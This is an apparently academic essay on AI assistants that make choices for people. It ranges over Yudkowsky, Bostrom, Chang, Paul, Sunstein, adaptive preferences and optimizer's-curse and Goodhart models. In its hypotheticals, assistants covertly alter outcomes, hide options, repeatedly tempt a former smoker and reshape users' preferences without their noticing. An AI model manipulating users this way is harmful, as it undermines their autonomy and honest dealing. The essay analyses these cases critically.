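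Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 outright and leaves her to earn what she can. The table also includes a case in which she earns $500,000.

| What she earns | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 (gift of $250) | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 (gift of $500,000) | $1,500,000 |
| $0 | $1,000,000 (gift of $1,000,000) | $1,000,000 |

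With the top-up, her total is the same however much she earns, while with the flat gift, every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. In the case that actually happens, the flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the top-up, yet it leaves her with more control over how things turn out.

Whether her work matters depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine her working less. If we hold the AI's gift fixed, her work makes nearly all the difference, because the AI hands over $250 and leaves, and that is all she would have if she then stopped working. If we let the AI's prediction change along with her decision, her work makes no difference. Philosophers argue about the same issue in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box and leave a second one behind. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box,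 so he lets the prediction change with the decision.

We may not have to settle that puzzle. One reader of the essay suggested asking what the AI would have done if she had worked harder or less hard. If an AI tops her up every year based on how hard she worked the year before, slacking this year causes a larger gift next year, and she would soon notice that her work made no difference to her total.

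People might also prefer the flat gift just because it makes her richer. A variant of Yudkowsky's example rules this out. In it, the AI gives her the same million, but chooses that amount so that she ends up with exactly $1,999,750. Her work, the gift and her total are the same as with the flat gift. But if she had been going to earn less, the AI would have given her more, so she has no more control over her total than she had with the $250.

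A more serious objection is that if the money, the work and the gift are all the same, it shouldn't matter how the AI arrived at its decision. Yudkowsky replies that this depends on what we are trying to do. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care how it happened or whether he or the AI did it. But he does care about his own part in how his life goes, and a helper meant to give him what he values has to take that into account.

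The reply shows that someone can reasonably want more than results, but not that a person without this preference loses anything. A hedonist will still ask whether that person could feel the difference. The reply does help separate decisions people want to make themselves from those they just want done. For most people, buying a kettle belongs in the second group, along with curing cancer.

An assistant could do something similar with holidays by making sure that the traveller rates every trip at least eight out of ten. When she picks a bad hotel, it quietly pays for a better room and has the restaurant move her table away from the loudspeaker. She still chooses every summer, but her choices no longer affect how good the week is, and she can't learn from her mistakes because she never finds out about them. If the assistant instead added €300 to her budget each year, a good choice would still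 turn out better than a bad one.

Human helpers rarely have this much control, because they can't foresee everything and so leave some of the future for the other person to shape. Yudkowsky also worries that people who believe help will always come feel less need to use their own strength. He gives the example of children who grow up with large trust funds and never become strong, though he says this isn't true of all such children. He would prefer to help people by giving them a world with better but stable rules that they can use for their own ends.

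### Offers that do harm

Gerald Dworkin argued in an essay that more choice isn't always better. Choosing takes time and information. It also brings responsibility, because others can blame a person for what happens if she could have chosen otherwise. An AI assistant saves her most of that time, but it may add to the blame, since a father who can compare many holidays in five minutes has less excuse for booking a dull one.

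Yudkowsky's essay *Harmful Options* argues that extra options can hurt people. An ideally rational agent could simply ignore an option it knew was worse, but for people, and even for computers with limited time, evaluating options takes work. A one-line chess program, for example, would be invincible if its only legal move were the winning one. People also feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, so someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may feel the loss of the other thirteen. Experiments on whether large menus make people less happy have had mixed results.

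Yudkowsky argues that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. He imagines a computer game with a hard route to the goal and a corridor that bypasses all the enemies, always visible at the edge of the screen. A player who never uses the corridor may still enjoy the game less, because she could have skipped every fight. He also imagines a devil who makes someone miserable just by following him around and offering him wishes, without granting any. One reader recognised the problem from Skyrim, which lets players lower the difficulty at any time. He was tempted to do so after every hard battle. This is only an anecdote, but an assistant could have the same effect on many hobbies by offering to finish the crossword or plan the route.

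Options can do more harm when people take them. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, machines far more intelligent than people will give any adult what he asks for, including changes to his own mind, and no one may stop him from harming himself. Yudkowsky once thought a future much like this would be good, but he came to reject it because a single weak moment could ruin a long life, and people shouldn't have to be strong at every moment. He objects to a powerful AI giving people dangerous powers. He would rather let them gain such powers through their own work, in the hope that anyone able to do so has also learned to leave them alone.

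A much simpler system can cause both kinds of harm. Suppose a man has given up smoking, and his shopping assistant has learned from his old orders that he buys cigarettes late in the evening. Every night at eleven, it offers to have some delivered. If he refuses, he has to resist again the next night. If he accepts once, he may be smoking again by the weekend. He would have been better off without the offer, although it gave him an option he was free to turn down.

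But someone then has to decide which offers to hold back. When a reader asked whom we should trust to remove our choices, Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in removing choices from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents and suggested that a far more intelligent AI might be another. Today's shopping assistants seem unlikely to qualify as an exception, because they are made by companies that sell things.

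Wall's discussion of enticing options suggests a more modest rule, based on what the person wanted before the option enticed her. The former smoker could tell the assistant in the morning never to mention cigarettes, and it would respect his choice by not mentioning them at night. But Wall adds that people also have an interest in being open to new ways of living, some of which will entice them. A filter that blocked every temptation to depart from current plans might have kept a contented accountant from trying the pottery class that changed her life.

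### Activities that lose their point

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all paid work, but people can still find purpose in hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, even most of these activities lose their practical point. People wouldn't need to exercise if tiny machines could condition the body during sleep, or to study if an AI could edit new skills directly into the brain.

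Other reviewers mention activities closer to what assistants do now. Chace lists shopping, gardening and collecting antiques among the pastimes that come to feel pointless, and Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* also includes shopping. Someone who spends Saturdays looking for the right lamp partly enjoys the search and partly wants the lamp. If her assistant can already predict which lamp she would choose and have it delivered by noon, she can still go to the shops, but the search would probably feel pointless because she would know it wasn't necessary.

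Bostrom thinks people could respond by giving themselves goals. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he gave the example of golf. Getting the ball into eighteen holes matters only because players decide that it does, and they also decide that they may move it only with a club. The limit on the means is part of the goal, so no machine can achieve it for them. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) similarly notes that sport has not suffered much from superhuman machines, and that some wealthy families cook for themselves when they could hire a chef.

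Golf is also evidence against Yudkowsky's worry about the corridor. A golfer could always pick up the ball and drop it in the hole, but having that option hardly seems to spoil the game. This may be partly because golfers all accept the same rule and nobody keeps offering to carry the ball for them. If so, much of the harm comes from repeated offers, and an assistant that waited to be asked would do less harm.

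Goals that people make up may not be enough for everyone. Hammerton thinks some would still be hurt by knowing that nothing they do is needed, and he criticises Bostrom for not explaining how to weigh a loss of meaning against great pleasure. Relationships may give people a better reason to do things themselves. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that replacing a parent with a robot would lose the value of continuing the relationship between that parent and child, even if the robot were better at the job and nobody noticed the switch. A birthday present chosen by a sister might still matter for the same reason, even if an AI assistant would have chosen a better one.

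Present assistants are far from making everything people do redundant, but activities can lose their point one at a time. Someone who likes working out flight connections may have to treat it as a hobby when an assistant can do it, and may feel a little self-conscious about that.

### Choosing not to choose

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that handing over a decision can itself be an autonomous act. People may prefer not to choose because they are busy, know too little, or don't want to be responsible for the result. Insisting that they choose anyway is, in Sunstein's view, a form of paternalism, because it overrides what they have decided about their own time and attention.

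Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts can support him. If the traveller has thought about how much she hates comparing hotels and is glad to let the assistant do it, she is acting on a desire that she endorses. Dworkin used the example of Odysseus (Ulysses), who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. He limited his freedom for a while to do what he really wanted. People also give up choices for much more ordinary reasons. One reader of *Harmful Options* explained that in shops he tells the salesperson what he needs, checks only that the suggestion fits, and buys it.

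Wall's account puts a limit on this. He uses Joel Feinberg's distinction between living autonomously and living a life that one autonomously chose. Mill discussed women who, in his view, freely entered polygamous marriages that left them with little freedom. They had chosen their lives, but in Wall's view they weren't living autonomously. He prefers to judge autonomy by the whole pattern of a life, because otherwise we would overlook the freedom the women lost after marrying. But he can't forbid all binding commitments, since making them is one of the main ways people shape their lives. The limit must therefore lie somewhere between an equal marriage and giving up every later decision, and he doesn't say exactly where.

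*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a case in which delegation clearly goes too far. A vastly intelligent AI relieves people of the fatigue of making decisions by deciding what they eat, whom they date, what work they do and how they vote. They become happy slaves and can no longer set their own goals. We can accept Sunstein's argument without approving of this, because a person can endorse delegating one decision without endorsing delegating all of them. The example also doesn't show that there is anything wrong with letting an assistant book a hotel.

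If Mill was right that people develop judgement only by using it, then the more decisions a person hands over, the harder it may be to take them back.

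## Hard choices and preferences that change

Some choices may have no best option, although the examples so far have assumed that one of the million holidays was best for the traveller and that a good enough assistant could find it. Two options can be so different in kind that neither is better, or choosing one can change the standards by which the person will later judge it.

### A lawyer or a philosopher

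The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines someone who could become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law offers financial security and philosophy offers intellectual excitement. After thinking hard about both, she judges that neither career is better for her. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that it doesn't follow that the careers are equally good and that she might as well toss a coin.

Suppose the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary, making the legal career better than it was. If the two careers were exactly equally good before, law must now be better than philosophy, and she should choose it. But she may well find that she still can't decide. In that case, the two careers weren't equally good to begin with. If she were choosing between two nearly identical jobs at the same firm, she would immediately take the one that paid $1,000 more.

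This is the small-improvement argument. If it works, law is neither better nor worse than philosophy, and the two aren't equally good. Chang says they are on a par, which she regards as a fourth way for two options to compare. In *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017), she explains that options on a par really do differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either of them.

One objection is that one of the careers is better and the woman just can't tell which, so a system with more information might be able to tell her. Chang replies with a case in which there is nothing more to find out. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. Nobody else can correct you about that. The example is convincing for drinks but less so for careers, because the woman hasn't yet experienced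 either one.

Other philosophers think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and Chang has conceded that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule this out. Still others think such careers can't be compared at all. Chang's reply, applied to this case, is to imagine the philosophy career getting slightly worse in one respect at a time, until it is a miserable job that is plainly worse than law. She argues that no single small step could turn two careers that can't be compared into two that can, so the original careers must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as removing one hair at a time can seem to prove that nobody is bald.

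An assistant mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because there is no best career for it to find if the two are on a par, incomparable or a borderline case of "better". Only the first objection, that she is ignorant, implies that there is an answer she doesn't know. But a system that gives every option a single score can't represent parity, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. The harbour room, which scored 0.73 to the farmhouse's 0.66, looks clearly better even if the traveller would have said that neither was.

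Chang thinks there are two reasonable ways to choose between options on a par. The woman can commit to one by putting herself behind something it offers, such as security, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Or she can drift into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. If Chang is right, an assistant that chooses for someone in this position makes no mistake about value, but it takes away a chance for that person to decide what kind of person to be. This applies to minor choices too, since Chang's examples include hairstyles and toaster ovens. It may seem odd, though, that someone can create a reason by an act of will, particularly as Chang allows the woman to undo her commitment a moment later.

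### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) opens with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire at midnight. Your friends who accepted are delighted and sure that you would be too. But you can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, and becoming vampires may have caused your friends' delight.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about. Tasting a strange new fruit may teach you something in this way without changing what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a child. People often try to decide whether to have one by comparing their present life with how they imagine life as a parent, but Paul argues that they can't yet know what that life would be like for them. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*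 (2015), she concludes that a choice based on what they imagine isn't rational, whether they have a child or stay childless.

Critics reply that people can know a good deal in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* mentions people who have helped raise a much younger sibling, and graduate students who already know what it is like to be short of money and sleep. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can make a sensible guess about how a yellow one tastes. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that such resemblances often give us enough partial knowledge to choose rationally. Paul responds that a person who has learned enough from a sibling has already had the transformative experience. This protects her definition but means that fewer first-time parents face the problem. Her case is stronger for someone born deaf who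 is deciding whether to gain hearing.

Someone deciding whether to become a parent would still have to work out which preferences should count, even with a perfect forecast of her feelings. Bykvist asks whether she should go by her present, career-driven preferences or the family-oriented ones she expects to develop.

### What AI can add to a decision

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks how far AI can help with easy, hard and transformative choices. He generously assumes that the person is rational, that the AI is unbiased and draws the right conclusions whenever relevant data exist, and that the person can roughly judge the AI's accuracy. To choose rationally, she lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total.

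AI can find information for any of these steps, such as which restaurants are within ten minutes' walk or how likely shellfish is to cause an allergic reaction (about 3%). It can also produce new information by predicting outcomes or directly predicting which option she would prefer. And it can write text that helps her think, as a conversation with a friend might.

In an easy choice, a person could in principle rank the options herself, and AI makes this faster and more accurate. Nobody can compare every film on Netflix, so it is rational to stop looking once further searching is probably not worth the effort. A good recommendation gets her to that point sooner. A weather app is more reliable than a glance at the sky, so over the years it will help her decide correctly more often whether to carry an umbrella.

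Villiger, drawing on the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, sees a danger even here. A recommender's predictions can become more accurate because it learns her tastes, or because her tastes move towards its predictions. If it keeps suggesting a kind of film that she only half enjoys, she may come to like it through repeated exposure.

Villiger defines a hard choice as one between options that are on a par. Someone happy to drift into an option without committing to it can use AI as a coin toss, while someone who wants to commit may find a reason by talking with a chatbot. His example is a person choosing between medicine and philosophy. While talking it over, she may realise that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Or she may read in the chatbot's answer that truth is worth pursuing whatever its use, and make that reason her own. But if she just does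 what the chatbot recommends, she hasn't committed to anything. She may find it hard to tell whether she has committed, since a persuasive answer can leave her feeling that the reason was hers all along.

AI also has trouble recognising hard choices from behaviour. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for someone and he commits to tennis. He will choose tennis again next week, just like someone who always preferred it. If he drifts instead, he may play football next week and look indifferent. Either way, a system that learns from his record would treat a matter for him to decide as a fact about his tastes. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag likely cases of parity.

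Villiger thinks AI can't tell someone facing a transformative choice, such as whether to become a parent, how much she would value each option. Other people's valuations of parenthood don't translate directly into hers, because utility has no shared scale. You can match two unmarked thermometers by putting both in freezing water and then in boiling water, but there seem to be no two experiences that could do the same for two people's utilities. Ratings from 1 to 7 are easier to collect, but people may mean different things by "liked", and liking is only part of value. Her own past choices don't help either, because none of them resembled this one. Villiger concludes that when the values of the options don't determine the rational choice, AI can't determine it either.

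### Data on people like her

One reply is that a system could find thousands of people who were much like her before they had children and report how they feel now, so she wouldn't need to imagine parenthood herself. Bioethicists have proposed a similar tool for patients who can't speak for themselves. This "patient preference predictor" would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient would choose, and a personalised version would also use the patient's own emails and posts.

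Villiger considers a woman who uses the personalised version to decide whether to become a parent. The system might count how many baby videos she watches, but that number is useless without a generalisation drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. The system could instead generalise from her own life, perhaps from the fact that she usually enjoys things she has written about warmly, but none of that evidence is about being a parent.

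This seems too strict as an objection to prediction. A doctor's forecast of how a patient will respond to a drug also combines facts about her with evidence from others, and it is still a forecast about her. A practical difficulty is knowing which other people someone resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on work by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of the people who have given birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural do. Neither a woman who plans to decline one nor a woman who hasn't decided knows that her own chance is 50%. With parenthood, perhaps nobody knows which traits make the difference. More data would reduce this problem but not remove it.

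Villiger also considers a chatbot trained on a person's data and then altered to simulate her as a parent. He doubts that she would learn more from talking to it than from talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

Suppose the predictions are accurate anyway, and that she would be equally glad whether or not she had a child. Sunstein has often evaluated attempts to influence people by whether they make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this standard gives no single answer when people would be happy either way, though they think other measures of welfare might. Villiger adds that how much weight to give present and future preferences is a normative question, so no prediction can answer it.

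Data could still settle some transformative choices. If a system reliably predicts that a woman would regret joining a sect, and joining also goes against everything she values now, her present and future selves agree, so it doesn't matter how she weighs them. Villiger's conclusion looks too pessimistic for such cases, though it is persuasive when her present and future standards conflict.

### Sour grapes

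Preferences can also change because of what people can't have. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this adaptive preference formation. The fox doesn't notice the change, unlike someone who can't afford to travel and deliberately sets out to enjoy local walks. The change also differs from learning. A person who has tried both city and country life and prefers the city will probably still prefer it after she has to leave, whereas the fox would presumably want the grapes again if they hung lower.

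The fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour and stops wanting them, so a simple desire theory of well-being implies that he loses nothing by going without. But adapting isn't always a mistake. A runner who loses the use of her legs may come to love wheelchair basketball, and it would be insulting to call that preference defective.

Later writers have tried to say when adaptation goes wrong. Ben Colburn (2011) focuses on hidden causes. The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Donald Bruckner (2009) argues that an adaptive preference can give a person good reasons if she endorses it on reflection. Serene Khader (2011) is concerned with preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions and that they would probably give up in better ones.

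A woman who always eats last and least because she thinks her husband and sons deserve more may sincerely endorse this preference. If she does, it would pass Bruckner's test but probably fail Khader's. Khader's account handles this case better, but it requires a definition of flourishing.

A traveller whose assistant never lists the mountains may come to say that she doesn't care for them. Khader's account gives little reason for concern, because nobody needs mountains to flourish. Colburn's might give one if her indifference would disappear once she learned how the assistant made its shortlists. She is also worse placed than the fox in one respect, because he knew the grapes were there and she may not know that the mountains were an option.

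### Wants that the system created

A system that induces a preference creates the want and also supplies what satisfies it. Christoph Fehige (1998) imagined that we paint a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman, Kate, a pill that makes her wish it were red. Her new wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that we have done her any good. Fehige holds that satisfying a new want only returns her to where she would have been without it. Heathwood would say that she does benefit if the red tree really appeals to her. The example is persuasive partly because Kate gets so little out of the tree. If the pill gave her a lifelong love of music, many people would side with Heathwood.

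A more modest worry is about evidence. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that if producers create the wants they satisfy, those wants can't show that production was urgently needed. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, extends this worry to AI systems that can alter how strong, noticeable or achievable a want seems. Ruan argues that when people buy or watch something after such influence, their choice doesn't by itself show that it benefits them. The greater the system's influence, the more we should ask for other evidence, including independent measures of well-being. Ruan also wants the person to endorse the preference on reflection, and the system's influence to be disclosed, open to challenge and reversible. A company therefore shouldn't use engagement as its only measure of welfare.

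The evidential part of this argument is strong and doesn't depend on any particular theory of well-being. Ruan also holds that satisfying an induced preference isn't the same as the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment that a person endorses and can revise. This claim depends on a theory that defines value as people's lasting capability to flourish and counts agency as part of it, so a hedonist needn't accept it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much AI systems change what people want.

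Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961 that people acquire nearly all their wants, beyond such things as food and shelter, from the society around them. Few people would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make novels worthless. *Endogenous preferences*, an article on the foundations of economics, examines whether economists can still judge welfare, given evidence that preferences are unstable and depend on context. If preferences with outside causes didn't count, hardly any would be left. So when an AI system's influence on preferences is objectionable, it must be for some more specific reason.

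### Four tests for a change

The table applies four possible tests to two cases. In the first, a girl's parents made her take piano lessons she hated, and as an adult she loves playing. In the second, a viewer's feed gradually gave her a taste for very short videos, and she is content with that taste.

| Test | The pianist | The viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Does she endorse the change afterwards? | Yes | Yes |
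| Would her earlier self have endorsed it? | No | Probably not, if she used to love long films |
| Did it come about in an acceptable way? | Probably, since her parents acted openly | Doubtful, if it depended on her not noticing |
| Can she reverse it? | She can stop playing, though she may always miss it | Only if she can still enjoy longer films |

Later endorsement is a weak test of a system that shapes people's standards, because people may endorse a choice whether it was good for them or the system only changed how they judge it. In L. A. Paul's vampire thought experiment, people who become vampires are glad they did, but becoming vampires also changed their preferences.

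Asking whether the earlier self would have approved of a change avoids relying on standards that the change itself altered, but it rules out too much, since the girl would have refused her lessons. The test works better for adults when they are asked to approve the process rather than the result. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who take a music class hoping to learn to value music they can't yet appreciate. They agree to the attempt without knowing exactly what they will come to love. The viewer could likewise ask her feed to broaden her taste in films without knowing which films she will end up liking.

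Judging a change in preferences by the process that caused it fits the common view that argument and practice are better ways to change someone than deception. But it is hard to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. Children pick up many tastes from their parents without anyone noticing, and few people would call that manipulation. Disclosing the influence helps but may not be enough, because a person can know that a feed is repeating something and still grow fonder of it.

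Reversibility is useful when nobody is sure whether a change is good, because it lets people correct a mistake. But having a child is irreversible and can still be a legitimate choice. Paul also notes that a person may be able to undo an action without undoing its effect on her. The viewer can easily delete the app, but this won't restore her patience for a three-hour film, and she may never try to regain it if the feed has left her with no wish to.

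Each test can go wrong by itself, but the tests don't all depend on the same evidence. An outsider can check how a system influences people, and whether they can leave it, without relying on their judgement, which the system may have altered. This is a good reason to give process and reversibility more weight for AI systems than we might for parents or friends.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

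In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a decision of this kind somewhat like a decision for a group, whose members are the person's past, present and future selves. Each self values the options by its own standards, and the person takes a weighted average:

value of an option = (past weight × past self's value) + (present weight × present self's value) + (future weight × future self's value)

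The future self in this sum is the one the option would produce. If she is unsure who she will become, she also weights each possibility by its probability.

Suppose that after five summers by the sea, the traveller is thinking of moving there. Her past self saved for years to buy a flat in the city. With invented values out of 10, the selves might judge the options like this:

| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self |
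|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the coast | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Stay in the city | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Staying scores 6.6 and moving 6.3 with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, but with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, moving scores higher, at 7.3 to 6.4. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom in setting the weights. He thinks past selves can have a claim when they made sacrifices that benefit the present self, and that people may care more about future selves who are closely connected to their present self.

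The method makes the disagreement between selves explicit, and it shows when the weights don't matter because every self prefers the same option. It also requires all the selves to use the same scale, which raises Villiger's thermometer problem again, this time within a single life. If an assistant chooses the weights without asking her, it may have made the decision for her.

An assistant could also change the values in the sum. Suppose it spends a year showing her charming coastal villages, until her future self would value living there at 10 instead of 9. With the first set of weights, moving then scores higher, 6.8 to 6.6, although the village is no better than before. She could prevent this by giving less weight to a future self whose tastes the assistant had shaped, but she would first have to decide which of the assistant's influences were legitimate.

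## Formal models of selection from very large option sets

An assistant has to estimate how good each option would be for the person, and its estimates contain errors. When it picks the option with the highest of a million estimates, that estimate is usually too high. Researchers can use mathematical models to estimate how much the person loses as a result, though the answer depends heavily on what they assume about the errors.

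### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the true values of the holidays follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The assistant's score for a holiday is its true value plus an error. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. The scores are unbiased, because the assistant is as likely to underrate a given holiday as to overrate it.

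A holiday can get a very high score because it is very good, because the assistant overrated it, or through some of each. On average,

expected true value = score × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Both variances are 1 here, so a holiday is worth half its score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that try changes to themselves and keep the best one. It also notes the formula's link to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of a selected animal's advantage its offspring will inherit.

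The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. Scores contain errors as well as true values, so they vary more, with a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten scores therefore averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18, and the holiday with that score is worth 1.09 on average. The same calculation works for larger option sets.

| Options searched | Score of the pick | True value of the pick | True value of the best option |
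|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this gap between score and value in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The gap is smaller when one option is much better than the others, but it shrinks slowly as that option's lead grows. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had understated the gap. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. The best option is still chosen 73% of the time.

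A disappointed traveller can still be better off with a larger search, because the pick from a million holidays is worth over three times as much as the pick from ten. If she could judge ten holidays perfectly herself, she would get 1.54 on average, less than the assistant achieves with a noisy search of a thousand. If the assistant searched all million, it would do about as well as she would even if its errors were three times as large as the real differences between holidays.

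### A better forecast of the same holiday

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what one would have expected before making it, which pulls high estimates down towards the average. In the traveller's case this means halving every score. The forecast for the pick from a million holidays drops from 6.88 to 3.44, which is right on average, but the holidays stay in the same order, so the assistant still picks the same one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates the goal of estimating accurately from that of choosing well, noting that someone who wants to minimise regret cares only about true outcomes and not about the estimates.

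The corrected forecast does matter when the traveller compares the assistant's pick with something she already knows. Suppose her favourite guesthouse is worth 3 to her, and the assistant's pick from a thousand new places scores 4.58. She would switch if she trusted the score, but the new place is worth only 2.29 on average.

The correction can also change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by forum user lukeprog, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled as holding 50 coins. The other nine each held 45, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest read 60. Similarly, a hotel with six glowing reviews may be worse than one with four thousand good reviews.

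An assistant can overrate its suggestions even if it considers only one option at a time. Suppose it proposes a new hotel only if it scores the new one higher than a traveller's usual hotel. Suppose also that the new hotel is actually worse, and that the standard deviation of the assistant's errors equals the difference in quality. The error will be large enough for the assistant to propose the new hotel about one time in six. In those cases, the average error is 1.53 times that difference, according to the calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

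The order of the top few options is also a very poor guide to their true value. Across all one million holidays, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71, but among the ten with the highest scores it is only about 0.2. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls such cases benign because the true value of the selected options still keeps rising.

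This gives a formal argument for shortlists, though their value depends on how well the traveller can judge a few options. If the assistant picks for her, she gets 3.44 on average. If it shows her its top ten and she can judge them perfectly, she gets about 4.3, and a list of three would give her about 3.9. But if she can't tell the ten apart and picks one at random, she gets only about 3.2.

### Errors with heavy tails

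When values and errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a good holiday and a large positive error together. A score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a value of 0 and an error of 6. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains that with heavy-tailed errors, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error.

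Suppose one error in 100 is larger than 10, one in 10,000 is larger than 100, and one in a million is larger than 1,000. Fake reviews could cause such errors, as could a €1,200 price entered as €12. The largest error will be roughly 3 among ten holidays, 30 among a thousand and 1,000 among a million, but the best true value among a million holidays is only about 5. The assistant will therefore almost always pick the holiday with the largest error. On average, that holiday is worth about 0, no better than one drawn at random.

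In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about a system that accepts only options whose score exceeds a threshold. If errors in the scores are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of accepted options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have thin enough tails and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. Moderate selection can help even in cases where very strict selection doesn't. In an example that Thomas and Kwa plot, the expected value first rises with stricter selection and then declines.

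El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for how selective a system can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. An assistant that picks one holiday from a million is far more selective than any of these limits allow. The same concern motivates quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the top one.

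If errors are independent of true value, the worst case is a pick no better than a random one. Majka and El-Mhamdi examine errors that depend on true value. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest, as they would if the worst hotels bought the most fake reviews. Stricter selection then drives the true value of the pick to its minimum, so the traveller would do better choosing a holiday at random.

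Normal errors can also do harm if they are large and tend to be highest for bad options. For normal distributions, the expected change in true value for each extra point of score is

(variance of true values + covariance) ÷ variance of scores

where the covariance measures how far errors rise and fall with true value. With a variance of 1 for true values and 4 for errors, and a covariance of −1.5, the scores have a variance of 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. The formula gives (1 − 1.5) ÷ 2 = −0.25, so each extra point of score means a holiday worth a quarter of a point less. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that true values vary more than errors do.

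To see whether real systems have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a piece of text. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 passages written by another model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, although they doubt that the errors are independent of true value. Both models were small and scored text, so the result is weak evidence about systems that rank hotels. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay also found independence implausible, because a measure can work well in ordinary conditions and fail completely in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. Sellers who learn what an assistant rewards could cause a similar failure, but Majka and El-Mhamdi leave such adversaries to future work.

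### Three ways to value an option set

So far, the traveller has cared only about how good her holiday is. Economists have also proposed measures of the value of the option set itself. Suppose she can choose between a farmhouse by the sea, a harbour hotel and a mountain hut. Today she wants the sea, but by the summer she is equally likely to want the sea or the mountains.

| Option | Value if she wants the sea | Value if she wants the mountains |
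|---|---|---|
| Farmhouse | 9 | 4 |
| Harbour hotel | 6 | 5 |
| Mountain hut | 2 | 8 |

The standard measure in economics is the value of the best option:

value of a set = highest value of any option in it

By her current tastes, having all three options is worth 9, the same as having only the farmhouse. She therefore loses nothing if the assistant books the farmhouse and the other two options disappear.

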